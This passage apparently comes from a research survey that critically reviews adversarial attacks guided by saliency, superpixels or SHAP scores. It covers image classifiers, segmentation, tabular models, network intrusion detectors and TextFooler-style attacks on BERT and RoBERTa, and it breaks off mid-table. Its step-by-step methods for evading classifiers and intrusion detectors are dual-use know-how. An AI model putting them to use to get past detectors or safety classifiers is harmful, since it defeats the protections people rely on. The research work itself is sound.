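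When it started from a basic gradient method, NAMEA fooled nine transformer-type targets 46.7% of the time on average and eight convolutional targets 51.0% of the time. The best competing attack scored 32.9% and 42.3%, and averaging the surrogates' predictions scored 20.3% and 27.6%. NAMEA's results ranged from 21.8% to 64.4% across targets. These figures are for complete attacks, so part of the gain may come from how NAMEA combines and adjusts the gradients rather than from the saliency maps.

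*ALDA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) disturbs the high-scoring areas, which is the more usual approach. It uses Grad-CAM to find these areas, correct the attack's steps and create varied copies of the image for the attack to work on. The paper reports an average gain of about 3.6% in success rate over earlier transfer attacks on ImageNet.

Attribution scores can also help to choose the surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples transfer better from adversarially trained surrogates. It looks for the reason with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the input. The scores suggest that these surrogates rely on more general features, which other models share, so an attack on those features is more likely to work on other models too.

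Attacks can still transfer poorly when the surrogate is adversarially trained. In the GreedyPixel tests, three transfer attacks using such a surrogate fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on only 8.0%, 16.1% and 19.5% of the photographs. The attack with the lowest rate succeeded on 94.9% when the surrogate and the target were the same model. These tests did not include an undefended surrogate, so they do not directly contradict *Defense That Attacks*.

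### What the guide costs

Attackers who have to query the target for their scores need many queries before the attack begins. LIME takes 1,000 by default, including in the R version from tidymodels, and RISE usually needs more. Each RISE mask needs its own pass through the model, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out. *RISE* (2018) used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses 4,000.

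The papers treat these costs differently:

| Attack | Source of the scores | Reported queries per image | Are the guide's queries included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Target's Jacobian | None reported; the attacker has the weights | Not applicable |
| XSub | Explanations from the service | "Constant", no number given | No count given |
| SPARC | Target's answers to masked images | 72 untargeted, 1,614 targeted | Yes |
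| GreedyPixel | Surrogate's gradients | 1,997 on CIFAR-10, 13,152 on ImageNet | The guide uses none |
| NAMEA | Grad-CAM on surrogates | 0 | The guide uses none |

XSub could need many more queries if the service returns no explanations and the attacker uses LIME instead. Scoring the original image and ten candidates for the golden sample would then take 11,000 queries. The attacker could reuse the golden sample for other images, but each new image would still need 1,000 queries.

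SPARC's total of 72 includes the masks, so the average number of masks must be below 72. Ho and colleagues do not give the exact number, but it is far fewer than the thousands RISE normally uses, so the scores must be much noisier. Suppose there are 50 masks, each superpixel is visible in half of them, and the classifier's confidence varies between copies with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each score then has a standard error of 0.3 / √25 = 0.06, compared with 0.007 for 4,000 masks. Fifty masks may be enough to find one or two dominant superpixels, but they can't reliably rank the rest.

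The GreedyPixel results give a rough idea of when a guide saves more queries than it uses. On CIFAR-10, ordering the pixels by the target's own gradients saved 710 queries compared with a random order. A LIME explanation takes 1,000 queries, so it would use more than it saved even if it ranked the pixels just as well. On ImageNet, the target's gradients saved 6,323 queries, so a guide of that quality would be worth using if it took 1,000 or even 4,000 queries, but not 8,000. A guide only as good as the surrogate's gradients would save 997 queries, about as many as LIME uses, though LIME's scores, one per superpixel, would probably rank the pixels less well than gradients do. These ImageNet savings are probably underestimates, because the 20,000-query limit cut off the longest searches.

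Taking scores from a surrogate avoids querying the target for them, but the attacker has to obtain or train a suitable model. Wang and colleagues used published surrogates trained for the same data sets as their targets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Someone attacking a private classifier with its own classes may have no such model. If they query the target to label training data for one, those queries should count toward the attack's total.

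## Can the image alone guide the search?

A searcher with no surrogate and few queries can still analyse the image. Programs that find distinctive points, patches of similar colour or the main object in a photograph need no queries, but they help only if they pick out places where the classifier is easy to fool.

### Distinctive points

SafeCV, the tool that changed a traffic-light network's answers by altering one or two pixels, uses SIFT (Scale-Invariant Feature Transform) to guide its search. SIFT finds areas that are darker or lighter than their surroundings, locates them precisely and describes the area around each one. Wicker and colleagues use four numbers for each of these keypoints: two coordinates, a size s and a response strength r.

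The keypoints do not cover the whole image, so SafeCV spreads each one into a bell-shaped distribution centred on the keypoint, with the keypoint's size as its standard deviation. It then adds the distributions together, weighting each by its share of the total response:

G(p) = Σᵢ φᵢ · [1 / (2πsᵢ²)] · exp(−‖p − kᵢ‖² / 2sᵢ²), where φᵢ = rᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼ.

Here p is a pixel's position and kᵢ is the position of keypoint i. (Wicker and colleagues print a product in place of the first sum, but a mixture of distributions is a sum.)

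Suppose an image has two keypoints, A and B, that are far apart. A has a response of 0.06 and a size of 2 pixels, and B has a response of 0.02 and a size of 4 pixels. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The pixel at the centre of A is 12 times as likely to be drawn as the one at the centre of B, because A has three times the weight and spreads it over a quarter of the area.

In SafeCV's random games, Player I picks a keypoint with probability φᵢ, and a pixel is then drawn from the distribution. The guide therefore acts as sampling weights that never reach zero, so the search can in principle change any pixel. In the handwritten 4, SIFT might mark the gap between the two upper arms, since it responds to both dark and light areas.

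Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, although earlier research found that the gradients of different networks point in unrelated directions. Wicker and colleagues infer that the shared weakness may lie in the image, which would be a reason to expect the image alone to guide the search. They do not test this inference, and a result from GreedyPixel counts somewhat against it. GreedyPixel needed fewer queries when it used a surrogate's gradients, which suggests that the gradients of different networks have something in common.

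Wicker and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of SafeCV with two white-box attacks, JSMA and CW. On MNIST, SafeCV changed 14.1 pixels on average, compared with 17 and 20 for two versions of JSMA and 8.5 for CW. The JSMA and CW figures come from another paper, and the attacks search in different ways. Wicker and colleagues report no runs that draw pixels uniformly at random, so the contribution of SIFT is unknown.

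They also argue that SIFT helps adversarial examples survive in the physical world, because it finds the same keypoints when an image is rotated or resized. They altered a photograph of a traffic light, printed it and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO, a network that recognises objects, still mistook the traffic light for things such as an oven or a microwave. This shows that some adversarial examples survive a change of camera position. SIFT's stability does not explain why, because it concerns where SIFT places its keypoints, not how YOLO responds to the altered pixels.

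### How SLIC forms superpixels

LIME scores superpixels by hiding them, but an attack can also use superpixels unscored. SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) is a common program for drawing them. It spaces a chosen number of centres evenly across the image, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position and colour of its pixels, and repeats.

"Nearest" takes both colour and position into account. Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025), in *Superpixel Attack*, give the formula as

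k = max(0, k_colour + α · k_space),

where

k_colour = √[(lᵢ − lⱼ)² + (aᵢ − aⱼ)² + (bᵢ − bⱼ)²] and k_space = √[(hᵢ − hⱼ)² + (wᵢ − wⱼ)²].

Here l, a and b are a colour's coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see, and h and w are the vertical and horizontal positions. Oe and colleagues call k a similarity, but a smaller k means a closer match.

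The weight α controls how much position matters. Suppose a pixel is 3 pixels from centre A, with a colour difference of 20, and 4 pixels from centre B, with a colour difference of 5.

| α | k to centre A | k to centre B | SLIC assigns the pixel to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.3 | 5.4 | B |
| 10 | 50 | 45 | B |
| 100 | 320 | 405 | A |

With a small α, SLIC's segments follow colour and can have ragged outlines. With α = 1,000, position outweighs colour so heavily that SLIC cuts the image into equal squares. The usual setting is 10.

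### Superpixel Attack

Superpixel Attack works under an L∞ limit ε and changes every colour value by either +ε or −ε. This leaves only the sign of each change to choose. Several earlier black-box attacks also flip the signs in one area at a time, but their areas are rectangles. Parsimonious Attack divides the image into equal squares, Square Attack picks squares at random, and SignHunter cuts the image into horizontal sections. Oe and colleagues replace the rectangles with superpixels:

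1. Start with a change of +ε everywhere, flip it to −ε everywhere, and send the image to the classifier.
2. Ask SLIC for up to four superpixels. Treat each colour channel of each superpixel as a separate area, which gives up to 12 areas.
3. Pick an untested area at random, flip the sign of the change throughout it, and send the new image.
4. Keep the flip if the loss is at least as high as the best so far. Otherwise undo it.
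5. After testing every area, ask SLIC for up to four times as many superpixels and return to step 3.

The loss is the highest confidence in a wrong class minus the confidence in the correct class, so a positive loss means the model misclassifies the image. Suppose these confidences are 0.25 and 0.60, which gives a loss of −0.35. If flipping the blue channel of the sky changes them to 0.28 and 0.52, the loss rises to −0.24 and the attack keeps the flip. If the next flip lowers the loss to −0.30, the attack undoes that flip.

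In the published pseudocode, the attack always accepts the first flip because there is no earlier loss to compare against. The search therefore starts, in effect, from a slightly darkened image and never tests the lightened one.

Each flip takes one query. The table shows how far the search can get if SLIC returns the full number of superpixels each time.

| Superpixels | Areas to test | Total queries so far |
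|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 |
| 16 | 48 | 61 |
| 64 | 192 | 253 |
| 256 | 768 | 1,021 |

A search of 100 queries ends partway through the 64 superpixels, and a search of 1,000 queries almost finishes the 256 superpixels, each of which covers about 196 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph. Starting with large areas lets the attack change the whole image with few queries. GreedyPixel cannot do this because it tests one pixel at a time.

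The superpixels determine only which colour values change sign together. The search takes them in random order at each level, whereas SPARC takes its superpixels in order of score.

Oe and colleagues tested the attack on 19 ImageNet models from RobustBench, 18 of them defended, using 5,000 images and a perturbation limit of 4/255. On average, its success rate was 1.65 percentage points higher than that of the best rival for each model after 100 queries, and 2.10 points higher after 1,000. The table gives the success rates for five of the models after 1,000 queries.

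| Model | Parsimonious | Square | SignHunter | Superpixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 72.04% | 84.64% | 80.80% | 87.28% |
| ResNet-50, defended | 56.62% | 56.62% | 52.46% | 59.96% |
| ResNet-18, defended | 58.60% | 58.72% | 54.92% | 61.98% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem, defended | 31.02% | 30.38% | 28.76% | 32.56% |
| Swin-L, defended | 28.18% | 27.44% | 25.86% | 29.90% |

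The gains were small, but Superpixel Attack came first on all 19 models after 1,000 queries and on 18 after 100. The exception was the undefended ResNet-50, where it trailed SignHunter by 2.52 points. SignHunter's horizontal sections may suit undefended networks, but Superpixel Attack was ahead on this model by 1,000 queries.

The success rates include images that the models already misclassified, which hides part of the difference between the attacks. In the sample that Reznik and colleagues used, Swin-L misclassified 20.3% of the unchanged images. If the rate was the same here, Superpixel Attack fooled Swin-L on about 12% of the images it had classified correctly, and Parsimonious Attack on about 10%. Superpixel Attack would then have produced about a fifth more new errors, although the two success rates differ by only 1.72 points.

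The comparison is also rather old. *Superpixel Attack*, a preprint of the same work, appeared in September 2023, and the competing attacks date from 2019 to 2022. The comparison omits newer attacks such as SPARC and GreedyPixel.

Drawing the superpixels with SLIC adds little to the running time. Oe and colleagues report that it takes less time than the classifier's calculations and accounts for only a very small share of the total in a search of 1,000 queries.

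### Why compact, evenly coloured segments work

The 19-model test changes both the areas and the search procedure, so it doesn't isolate how much the superpixels help. Oe and colleagues came closer in a smaller experiment, running their own search for 500 queries on a defended ResNet-18 and varying only how SLIC drew the areas. They tried ten values of α, positive and negative, with and without forcing each segment to be a single connected patch. A negative α groups distant pixels together, which makes the segments less compact.

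They measured two properties of the areas. The compactness of a segment is

Q = 4π × area / perimeter²,

which is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.50 for a rectangle of 2 × 8 pixels. The second property, colour variation, measures how far the pixels in a segment differ from the segment's average colour. The attack succeeded most often when the segments were compact and varied little in colour.

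The experiment includes a comparison with squares, which α = 1,000 produces. Squares are compact but ignore colour, so the finding suggests that following colour helped, though it rests on one model and one random seed.

The measure of colour variation also depends on segment size. It is the square root of the summed squared colour differences in a segment, divided by the number of pixels. If the standard deviation of the colours is 8, a segment of 100 pixels scores 0.8 and one of 400 pixels scores 0.4, so larger segments look more even than smaller ones with the same spread of colours. SLIC does not always return the number of segments requested, so some settings may have produced larger segments. Part of the apparent effect of colour could therefore be an effect of size.

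Oe and colleagues say that colour is a natural basis for choosing areas because it influences which change to add, but they do not test the mechanism. A likely explanation is that pixels of similar colour in a compact patch often belong to the same surface, so lightening any of them tends to move the classifier's confidence in the same direction. Flipping their signs together then loses little. A square that crosses the edge of an object may contain pixels that need opposite signs, so a single flip would be wrong for some of them. DeepGame's pooling of results has the same weakness.

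Superpixels can also help a change survive later processing. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes earlier attacks that change every pixel in a superpixel by the same amount to withstand resizing or image-processing defences. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, which can cancel changes that alternate from pixel to pixel but mostly preserves a change shared by a whole superpixel. Using more superpixels makes an attack more effective but less robust, because smaller superpixels behave more like separate pixels.

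### Saliency Attack

Superpixel Attack changes the whole image. *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead looks for changes that people will not notice, and allows them only on the main object. The saliency in its name is visual salience. A network called Pyramid Feature Attention scores each pixel from 0 to 1 for how strongly it stands out. The attack can change only pixels that score at least 0.1, so the scores serve as a mask.

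Dai and colleagues justify the mask by comparing it with saliency maps computed from a classifier's gradients. The bright parts of those maps roughly cover the main object, which a salient-object detector can find without access to the classifier.

Inside the mask, the attack looks for the smallest useful areas. Each pixel can change by +ε, change by −ε or stay as it is:

1. Resize the image to 256 × 256 pixels and divide it into blocks of 16 × 16. Keep only the parts inside the salient region.
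2. Try +ε and −ε on each block separately, and rank the blocks by how much the better choice raises the loss.
3. Take the best block and divide it into four. Flip the sign in each smaller block to see whether the loss rises further.
4. Keep the best improvement and divide that block in turn. Stop at single pixels or when no flip helps.
5. Go back up a level and try the next-best block.
6. If the classifier still answers correctly, start again with initial blocks half as wide.

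The average salient region covers about a third of the image, so it touches at least 90 of the 256 blocks. Two signs are tested on each block, so the first ranking alone takes at least 180 queries. By then, Superpixel Attack has already flipped every area at the levels of 4 and 16 superpixels.

Dai and colleagues tested the attack on Inception-v3 with 10,000 ImageNet photographs and an L∞ limit of 0.05, more than three times the 4/255 that Oe and colleagues used. The attack fooled the network on 84.3% of them within 3,000 queries, 92.4% within 10,000 and 94.8% within 30,000. Dai and colleagues chose the photographs at random and do not mention excluding those that Inception-v3 already misclassified, so these rates may be somewhat too high.

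They measured visibility with most apparent distortion (MAD), the measure that agreed best with human ratings in an earlier comparison, and treated changes scoring 30 or less as practically invisible. Within 10,000 queries, the successful attacks changed 3.4% of the pixels on average, with an L2 distance of 3.63 and a MAD score of 12.62. The attack succeeded with a MAD score of 30 or less on 85.8% of all photographs.

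Smaller changes were also harder for defences to detect. Feature Squeezing, which compares the classifier's outputs before and after simplifying an image, detected 21.2% of the images from Saliency Attack and 47.8% of those from Square Attack. A network trained on examples from all the attacks in the comparison detected 50.4% and 85.4% respectively.

### What confinement costs

The mask, the small blocks and the search all affect these results. Dai and colleagues also tested the mask on Square Attack and Parsimonious Attack by confining both to the salient region. The last three columns of the table are for 10,000 queries, and "success with low visibility" requires a MAD score of at most 30.

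| Attack | Success, 3,000 queries | Success, 10,000 queries | Pixels changed | MAD | Success with low visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 57.74 | 2.4% |
| Square, confined | 87.5% | 96.0% | 34.3% | 38.65 | 22.8% |
| Parsimonious | 92.4% | 98.5% | 100% | 53.01 | 14.8% |
| Parsimonious, confined | 88.9% | 96.0% | 35.5% | 45.44 | 12.6% |
| Saliency Attack | 84.3% | 92.4% | 3.4% | 12.62 | 85.8% |

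Dai and colleagues describe the loss of success as small, which is fair for the longer searches. But after 3,000 queries, the mask raised Square Attack's failure rate from 1.7% to 12.5%. The mask also did not always make changes harder to see. Parsimonious Attack's average MAD score fell, but fewer of its attacks succeeded with a score of 30 or less. Saliency Attack's changes are hard to see largely because it changes few pixels inside the region.

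A further test on 1,000 photographs kept Saliency Attack's search procedure the same and changed only where it could work.

| Area open to the search | Success | Average queries | Pixels changed | MAD | Success with low visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient region | 93.6% | 1,958 | 3.8% | 12.88 | 86.2% |
| Whole image | 95.5% | 2,563 | 4.2% | 16.35 | 79.6% |
| Background only | 78.2% | 3,128 | 6.5% | 21.58 | 57.0% |

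Searching only within the mask took 24% fewer queries than searching the whole image, but the success rate was 1.9 percentage points lower. This is good evidence that visual salience can guide an attack on this classifier. The background usually covers more of the image than the salient region, yet searching it took more queries and succeeded less often. Dai and colleagues also found that searches of the salient region and of the whole image often arrived at the same or nearly the same changes. In those cases, the mask led the search to places it would have found anyway, but with fewer queries.

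But changes to the background alone fooled the classifier on more than three-quarters of the photographs, so a defence that protected only the main object would leave most images open to attack.

The search procedure mattered much more than the mask. When Dai and colleagues kept the same salient region but replaced repeated division into smaller blocks with a simpler greedy search, the success rate fell from 93.6% to 56.0%. They tested only one undefended network and left adversarially trained models to future work.

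### Superpixels on a surrogate

An attack can also combine superpixels with scores from a surrogate, as *SMP-Attack* does (Yang, Liu and Ming, 2025). It belongs to a family of transfer attacks that try to disrupt the intermediate features a surrogate relies on most. These attacks find such features by making many altered copies of the image, computing the gradient with respect to the surrogate's intermediate features for each copy, and averaging the results (Luo, 2025). Averaging favours features that matter across many copies, which are more likely to matter to other models too.

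The copies differ in which parts of the image the attack has altered. Among earlier attacks, FIA alters separate pixels and RPA alters square patches. SMP-Attack uses SLIC superpixels of several sizes and shapes, so its patches depend on the image, but its scores still come from the surrogate.

The supplement to *SMP-Attack* reports results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Against ten other convolutional networks, FIA succeeded on 78.1% of attempts on average, RPA on 83.9% and SMP-Attack on 86.8%. The supplement's own averages are slightly higher because they include the surrogate. Against eleven vision transformers, the averages were 41.2%, 48.8% and 52.6%, respectively. The squares did slightly better than the superpixels on the three defended transformers.

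SMP-Attack also uses one of its ten rounds to disrupt an early layer of the surrogate, so these gains are not all due to superpixels. In a separate comparison of patch types, superpixels that vary in both size and shape performed best. The supplement's own figures show that SMP-Attack did not have the highest average in every black-box setting, although the supplement says it did. For example, with VGG-19 as the surrogate and the same add-on for every attack, the rival MFAA averaged 96.6% on convolutional networks and SMP-Attack averaged 95.8%.

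### Regions from the target's own answer

Some targets normally output a map of the image. A semantic segmentation model, for example, assigns every pixel a class, such as road, person or traffic sign. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) uses this map to guide an attack. It sends the original image to the target once and makes each predicted class a separate region. These regions depend on the target, as groups based on attribution scores do, but finding them takes only one query and doesn't require the model's confidences. The map gives the predicted class at each pixel but not how easily that prediction would change, so the regions have no scores.

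SegPAR then trains a small network, the agent, to choose pixels by trial and error. For each region, the agent receives the smallest rectangle of the image that contains the region and assigns each pixel a probability, which is zero for pixels outside the region. The agent samples pixels according to these probabilities and sets each of their colour channels to 0 or 255. The target's new labels determine the reward, and successful changes accumulate from step to step.

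Song and colleagues also changed the reward. The standard version counts every pixel whose label has changed since the previous step. If one step turns a pixel from "road" to "building" and a later step turns it back, the agent earns a point both times. Their version compares each label with the original prediction, so the agent gains a point only for a new error and loses one when a label reverts.

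Mean intersection over union (mIoU) was used to measure the damage. For each class, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap is divided by the total area they cover, and the results are averaged over the classes. With at most 1,000 queries per image, SegPAR lowered the score of PSPNet, a convolutional network, from 0.793 to 0.057 on 100 street scenes by changing 3.53% of the pixels. RFPAR, an earlier attack that searches the whole image, lowered it to 0.153 by changing 4.61%. On SegFormer, a transformer, SegPAR lowered the score from 0.802 to 0.341, and RFPAR lowered it to 0.566.

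Song and colleagues compared SegPAR and RFPAR on another network, DeepLabV3, using the standard reward for both to separate the effect of the regions from that of the new reward. The scores of most classes fell faster under SegPAR, and those for traffic signs, traffic lights and people dropped sharply within about 200 queries. This supports searching by region, although the two attacks also differ in how their agents pick pixels.

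mIoU favours an attack that spreads its changes over all the classes, because a traffic sign covering a few hundred pixels counts as much towards the score as a road that fills half the image. SegPAR is designed to change about 5% of the pixels in every region, so it damages small classes that a search of the whole image may miss. An attacker who wanted to mislabel as many pixels as possible might gain less from the same regions.

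## Does the approach work on tables, network traffic and text?

A bank's table of loan applications might list each applicant's age, income, type of job and past defaults. Each column is an input dimension, but the columns hold different kinds of data, unlike the pixels of the handwritten 4, which are all shades of grey. Adding 0.1 to a type of job makes no sense. Applicants can't change their age, and some combinations, such as a salary without a job, are invalid. Distances also depend on the units. Raising an income by £1,000 is an L2 change of 1,000 if the table records income in pounds, but of 1 if it uses thousands of pounds.

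Superpixels work because neighbouring pixels often belong together, but the order of a table's columns is usually arbitrary. A table therefore has no natural segments, and a search has to rely more on attribution scores. These are easier to compute for a table, because SHAP values can be calculated exactly when there are only ten or so columns.

### Ranking the columns of a table

Attacks on tables have used importance scores for some time. *MISLEAD* (2024) builds SHAP into such an attack and names an earlier one, the Feature Importance Guided Attack. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, use SHAP to attack classifiers that return only a label:

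1. Compute a SHAP value for every column of the row under attack.
2. Draw a column at random, with odds proportional to its absolute SHAP value. If it holds a number, shift the number by a random amount within the valid range. If it holds a category, swap in another valid one.
3. Allow larger and larger changes until the classifier's label changes. Keep the last row with the old label and the first with a new one.
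4. Repeatedly halve the gap between these two rows to find a misclassified row close to the decision boundary.
5. Move columns back towards their original values, one at a time, as long as the label stays wrong.

The attack measures the size of a change by a weighted distance,

d(x, x′)² = Σⱼ wⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²,

where wⱼ is the absolute SHAP value of column j. The scores therefore pull in two directions. If three columns have absolute values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the search draws the first column six times as often as the third, but the same change there adds six times as much to the squared distance. A column with a SHAP value of zero costs nothing to change, yet the search never draws it.

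Kazoom and colleagues tested eight models on five data sets. The table gives the ranges for seven of the models, which include decision trees, tree ensembles and TabPFN, a transformer designed for tabular data.

| Data set | Accuracy before the attack | Targeted success | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover Type | 76.2–83.6% | 95.4–97.6% | 10 |
| Credit Card Approval | 74.8–82.1% | 95.7–97.6% | 10 |
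| Titanic | 72.9–80.2% | 100% | 4.7–7.4 |
| Balance-Scale | 71.3–83.7% | 100% | 3.3–7.6 |
| TicTacToe | 71.3–79.5% | 100% | 3.6–7.5 |

The attack succeeded every time against the eighth model, the language model RoBERTa with no training on the tables. But the model classified only 29.6% of the Titanic rows and 22.5% of the TicTacToe rows correctly, worse than guessing between two classes.

The other success rates are also hard to interpret, because Kazoom and colleagues do not report how far the altered rows lie from the originals. They allow ten steps of size 0.1, which can move a value across its whole range if the columns run from 0 to 1. They also do not say whether the rates include rows that the model misclassified before the attack.

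In two of the data sets, the classifier's new label for an altered row may be correct. Balance-Scale describes weights on the two arms of a scale and their distances from the centre, and the classifier predicts which way the scale tips. Moving a weight can change which way it tips. Likewise, changing one square of a finished game of noughts and crosses can change who won.

It is also unclear how many queries the attack needs. Kazoom and colleagues describe it as needing few, but they report iterations, and one iteration can take several queries. By their analysis, the final step takes up to K queries per column, where K is the maximum number of updates to a column, so 12 columns with K = 10 could take 120 queries. They leave out the queries for SHAP and don't explain how an attacker who sees only labels would compute useful SHAP values. The averages of exactly 10 iterations are also odd,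 since 10 is the maximum and the attack is supposed to stop when it succeeds.

Kazoom and colleagues offer a proof that changing the column with the largest SHAP value is a sound step in the search, but they confuse a column's contribution to the prediction with the effect of changing it slightly. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with debts above £50,000, and an applicant owes £90,000. The debt column has a large positive SHAP value for "refuse". The update rule in the proof moves a column in the direction of its SHAP value's sign, so it would raise the debt, and the model would still refuse the applicant.

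No run in the paper draws columns at random. The nearest test on tables comes from a different problem, model extraction, in which an attacker queries a model to build a copy of it. *Cutpurse* (2026) compares columns chosen by SHAP with random ones for five types of model on six data sets. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the copies made with SHAP agreed with the original 0.16 percentage points less often than those made with random columns (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35). Individual results ranged from a gain of 9.8 points to a loss of 11.2, both on the same mushroom data set. Results for copying a model may not carry over to fooling one, but these are a reason not to assume that SHAP helps.

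Attacks on tables can also produce abnormal SHAP values. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) counts how many altered rows have such a value in at least one column, and suggests that a defender could use these values to spot attacks.

### Network traffic that still has to work

A network intrusion detector labels traffic as benign or malicious. Many detectors first turn each connection into a row of statistics, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. An attacker can't edit this row directly and has to send different packets that still carry out the attack. One change to the traffic can also alter several statistics.

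Okada, Jmila and colleagues (2024), in *XAI-driven adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors*, chose which statistic to change with integrated gradients, which require the detector's weights. The follow-up by Okada, Jmila and colleagues (2025), in *Xai-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors*, uses KernelSHAP, which needs only the detector's output scores. The method has five steps:

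1. Collect malicious connections that the detector missed, and use KernelSHAP to find the statistics that contributed most to these misses.
2. Plot the missed and the detected attacks along three of the top statistics, to see which way a detected attack would have to move.
3. Check how strongly each statistic correlates with the others.
4. Pick one that an attacker can change without disturbing the rest.
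5. Change how the attack sends its traffic, run it, and confirm that it still succeeds.

The scores describe the detector's misses in general, and every connection gets the same kind of change. SegPAR and SPARC instead compute new regions or scores for each image.

Okada and colleagues tested password guessing and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker injects code into a web page. They trained detectors on two public data sets and then on traffic from their own test network.

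| Attack | Detector's data set | Statistic changed | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | CIC-IDS2017 | Count of one packet flag | 95.65% |
| Password guessing | TON_IoT | Bytes sent by the client | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting | CIC-IDS2017 | Smallest segment size | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting | TON_IoT | Duration of the connection | 100% |

The evasion rate is the share of malicious connections that the detector labelled benign. The attacks still worked after every change. On CIC-IDS2017, the only data set in the earlier study, the black-box method matched the white-box rates.

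These results come from real packets, but the network consisted of two virtual machines. The detectors were small, with two hidden layers. The attacker also had to know which statistics the detector used and see its output scores, which Okada and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic.

Much of the guidance in the search came from the researchers' own judgment. For cross-site scripting on TON_IoT, the two highest-ranked statistics were the protocol and the connection state, neither of which the attacker could easily change. The researchers eventually chose duration, which ranked fifth. They did not try low-scoring statistics, so the experiment shows that the chosen changes work but not that the ranking was needed to find them.

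Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues compared SHAP with choosing inputs at random in *When Explanations Help Attackers* (2026). Their detector reads six values from each of the first ten packets of a connection, 60 inputs in all. They computed SHAP values for 100 malicious connections and found that the most important input was the fourth packet's time-to-live, a counter that limits how many hops a packet can make. Changing this one value got 94 of another 100 malicious connections past the detector. Trying up to three random inputs per connection, one at a time, succeeded on 54%.

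The random trials ran on the 100 connections used for SHAP, so the two rates come from different samples. The gap is still large, but random choice did well for a method that uses no information. If all connections were equally vulnerable, a 54% success rate from three draws would imply that 13 or 14 of the 60 inputs work on each connection. About ten draws would then reach 94%.

SHAP had another advantage, because the attacker could apply what worked on one set of connections to the next, while the random attack started afresh each time. Yet several time-to-live values worked in every trial of the random attack, so an attacker could have reused them without computing any SHAP values. A fairer comparison would be with a random search that also reuses what worked before.

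Mangiacapre and colleagues altered recorded values rather than sending new traffic. Their SHAP method, DeepSHAP, also requires the detector's weights. The main weakness may be specific to the dataset, in which benign connections usually had a time-to-live of 128 in the fourth packet and malicious ones never did. The detector had probably learned in part to recognise the machines in the test network.

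### Deleting words and replacing them

A text comes already divided into words, but a word has no nearby values as a pixel does. An attack has to replace it with another word, and the new text should mean the same as the old one. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which became a standard attack of this kind. It scores each word by deleting it and sending the rest of the text to the classifier, an idea that *TextBugger* (2018) had already used. If the classifier's answer Y stays the same, the score of word w in text X is

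I(w) = F(X, Y) − F(X without w, Y),

where F is the confidence. If the deletion changes the answer to another class Z, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in Z. Suppose that a classifier labels the review "a painfully dull film" negative with a confidence of 0.92.

| Word deleted | Confidence in "negative" | New answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.92 | Negative | 0 |
| painfully | 0.86 | Negative | 0.06 |
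| dull | 0.30 | Positive | 0.62 + 0.62 = 1.24 |
| film | 0.90 | Negative | 0.02 |

TextFooler drops common words such as "the" from the ranking and starts with the top word, here "dull". It looks up as many as 50 synonyms and keeps those that are the same part of speech and that, according to another model, leave the sentence with a similar meaning. It then tries each remaining synonym in the sentence and sends the result to the classifier. If any version changes the classifier's answer, the attack picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves to the next word. The ranking stays fixed, as in GreedyPixel's standard version.

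Scoring takes one query per word. Against BERT, a language model trained further for each task, the attack averaged 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 on reviews of about 215 words. Scoring accounted for only roughly 12% of the queries on the shorter reviews and 19% on the longer ones.

Jin and colleagues also replaced the ranking with a random choice of words, keeping the share of changed words the same:

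| Task | Words changed | BERT's accuracy before | After the ranked attack | After the random attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16.7% | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| News topics | 22.0% | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 18.5% | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

The ranked attack fooled BERT on 87% of the film reviews that BERT had classified correctly, and the random attack fooled it on 21%. For news topics, the figures are 87% and 14%. Ranking had a much larger effect here than ordering pixels did in GreedyPixel, plausibly because a few words such as "dull" express most of a review's verdict.

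The test favours the ranking somewhat. The ranked attack could continue until it succeeded, while the random attack had to stop at the share of words that the ranked attack had needed. The random attack may also have wasted changes on common words, because they are filtered out only in the ranking step. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the ranking reduces the number of words an attack must change, but it doesn't show how many texts a longer random search would attack successfully.

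More recent attacks keep the importance ranking and improve the search. *SEP-Attack* (2026) builds its adversarial texts on surrogate models. It replaces words in ranked order until the text differs too much from the original, then restores the less important words. L0-TRE does something similar with pixels.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends an attack that develops several partly altered versions of a text at once, so that one poor substitution does not ruin the search. It also compares two ways of ranking the words. One masks each word in turn and records how the classifier's output changes. The other uses LIME, with 500 altered copies of the text instead of the usual 5,000. The table gives the average number of queries per text and a combined score for success and similarity to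 the original, where 1 is best. BiLSTM is an older kind of network, and RoBERTa was trained adversarially.

| Task and model | Queries, LIME | Queries, masking | Score, LIME | Score, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
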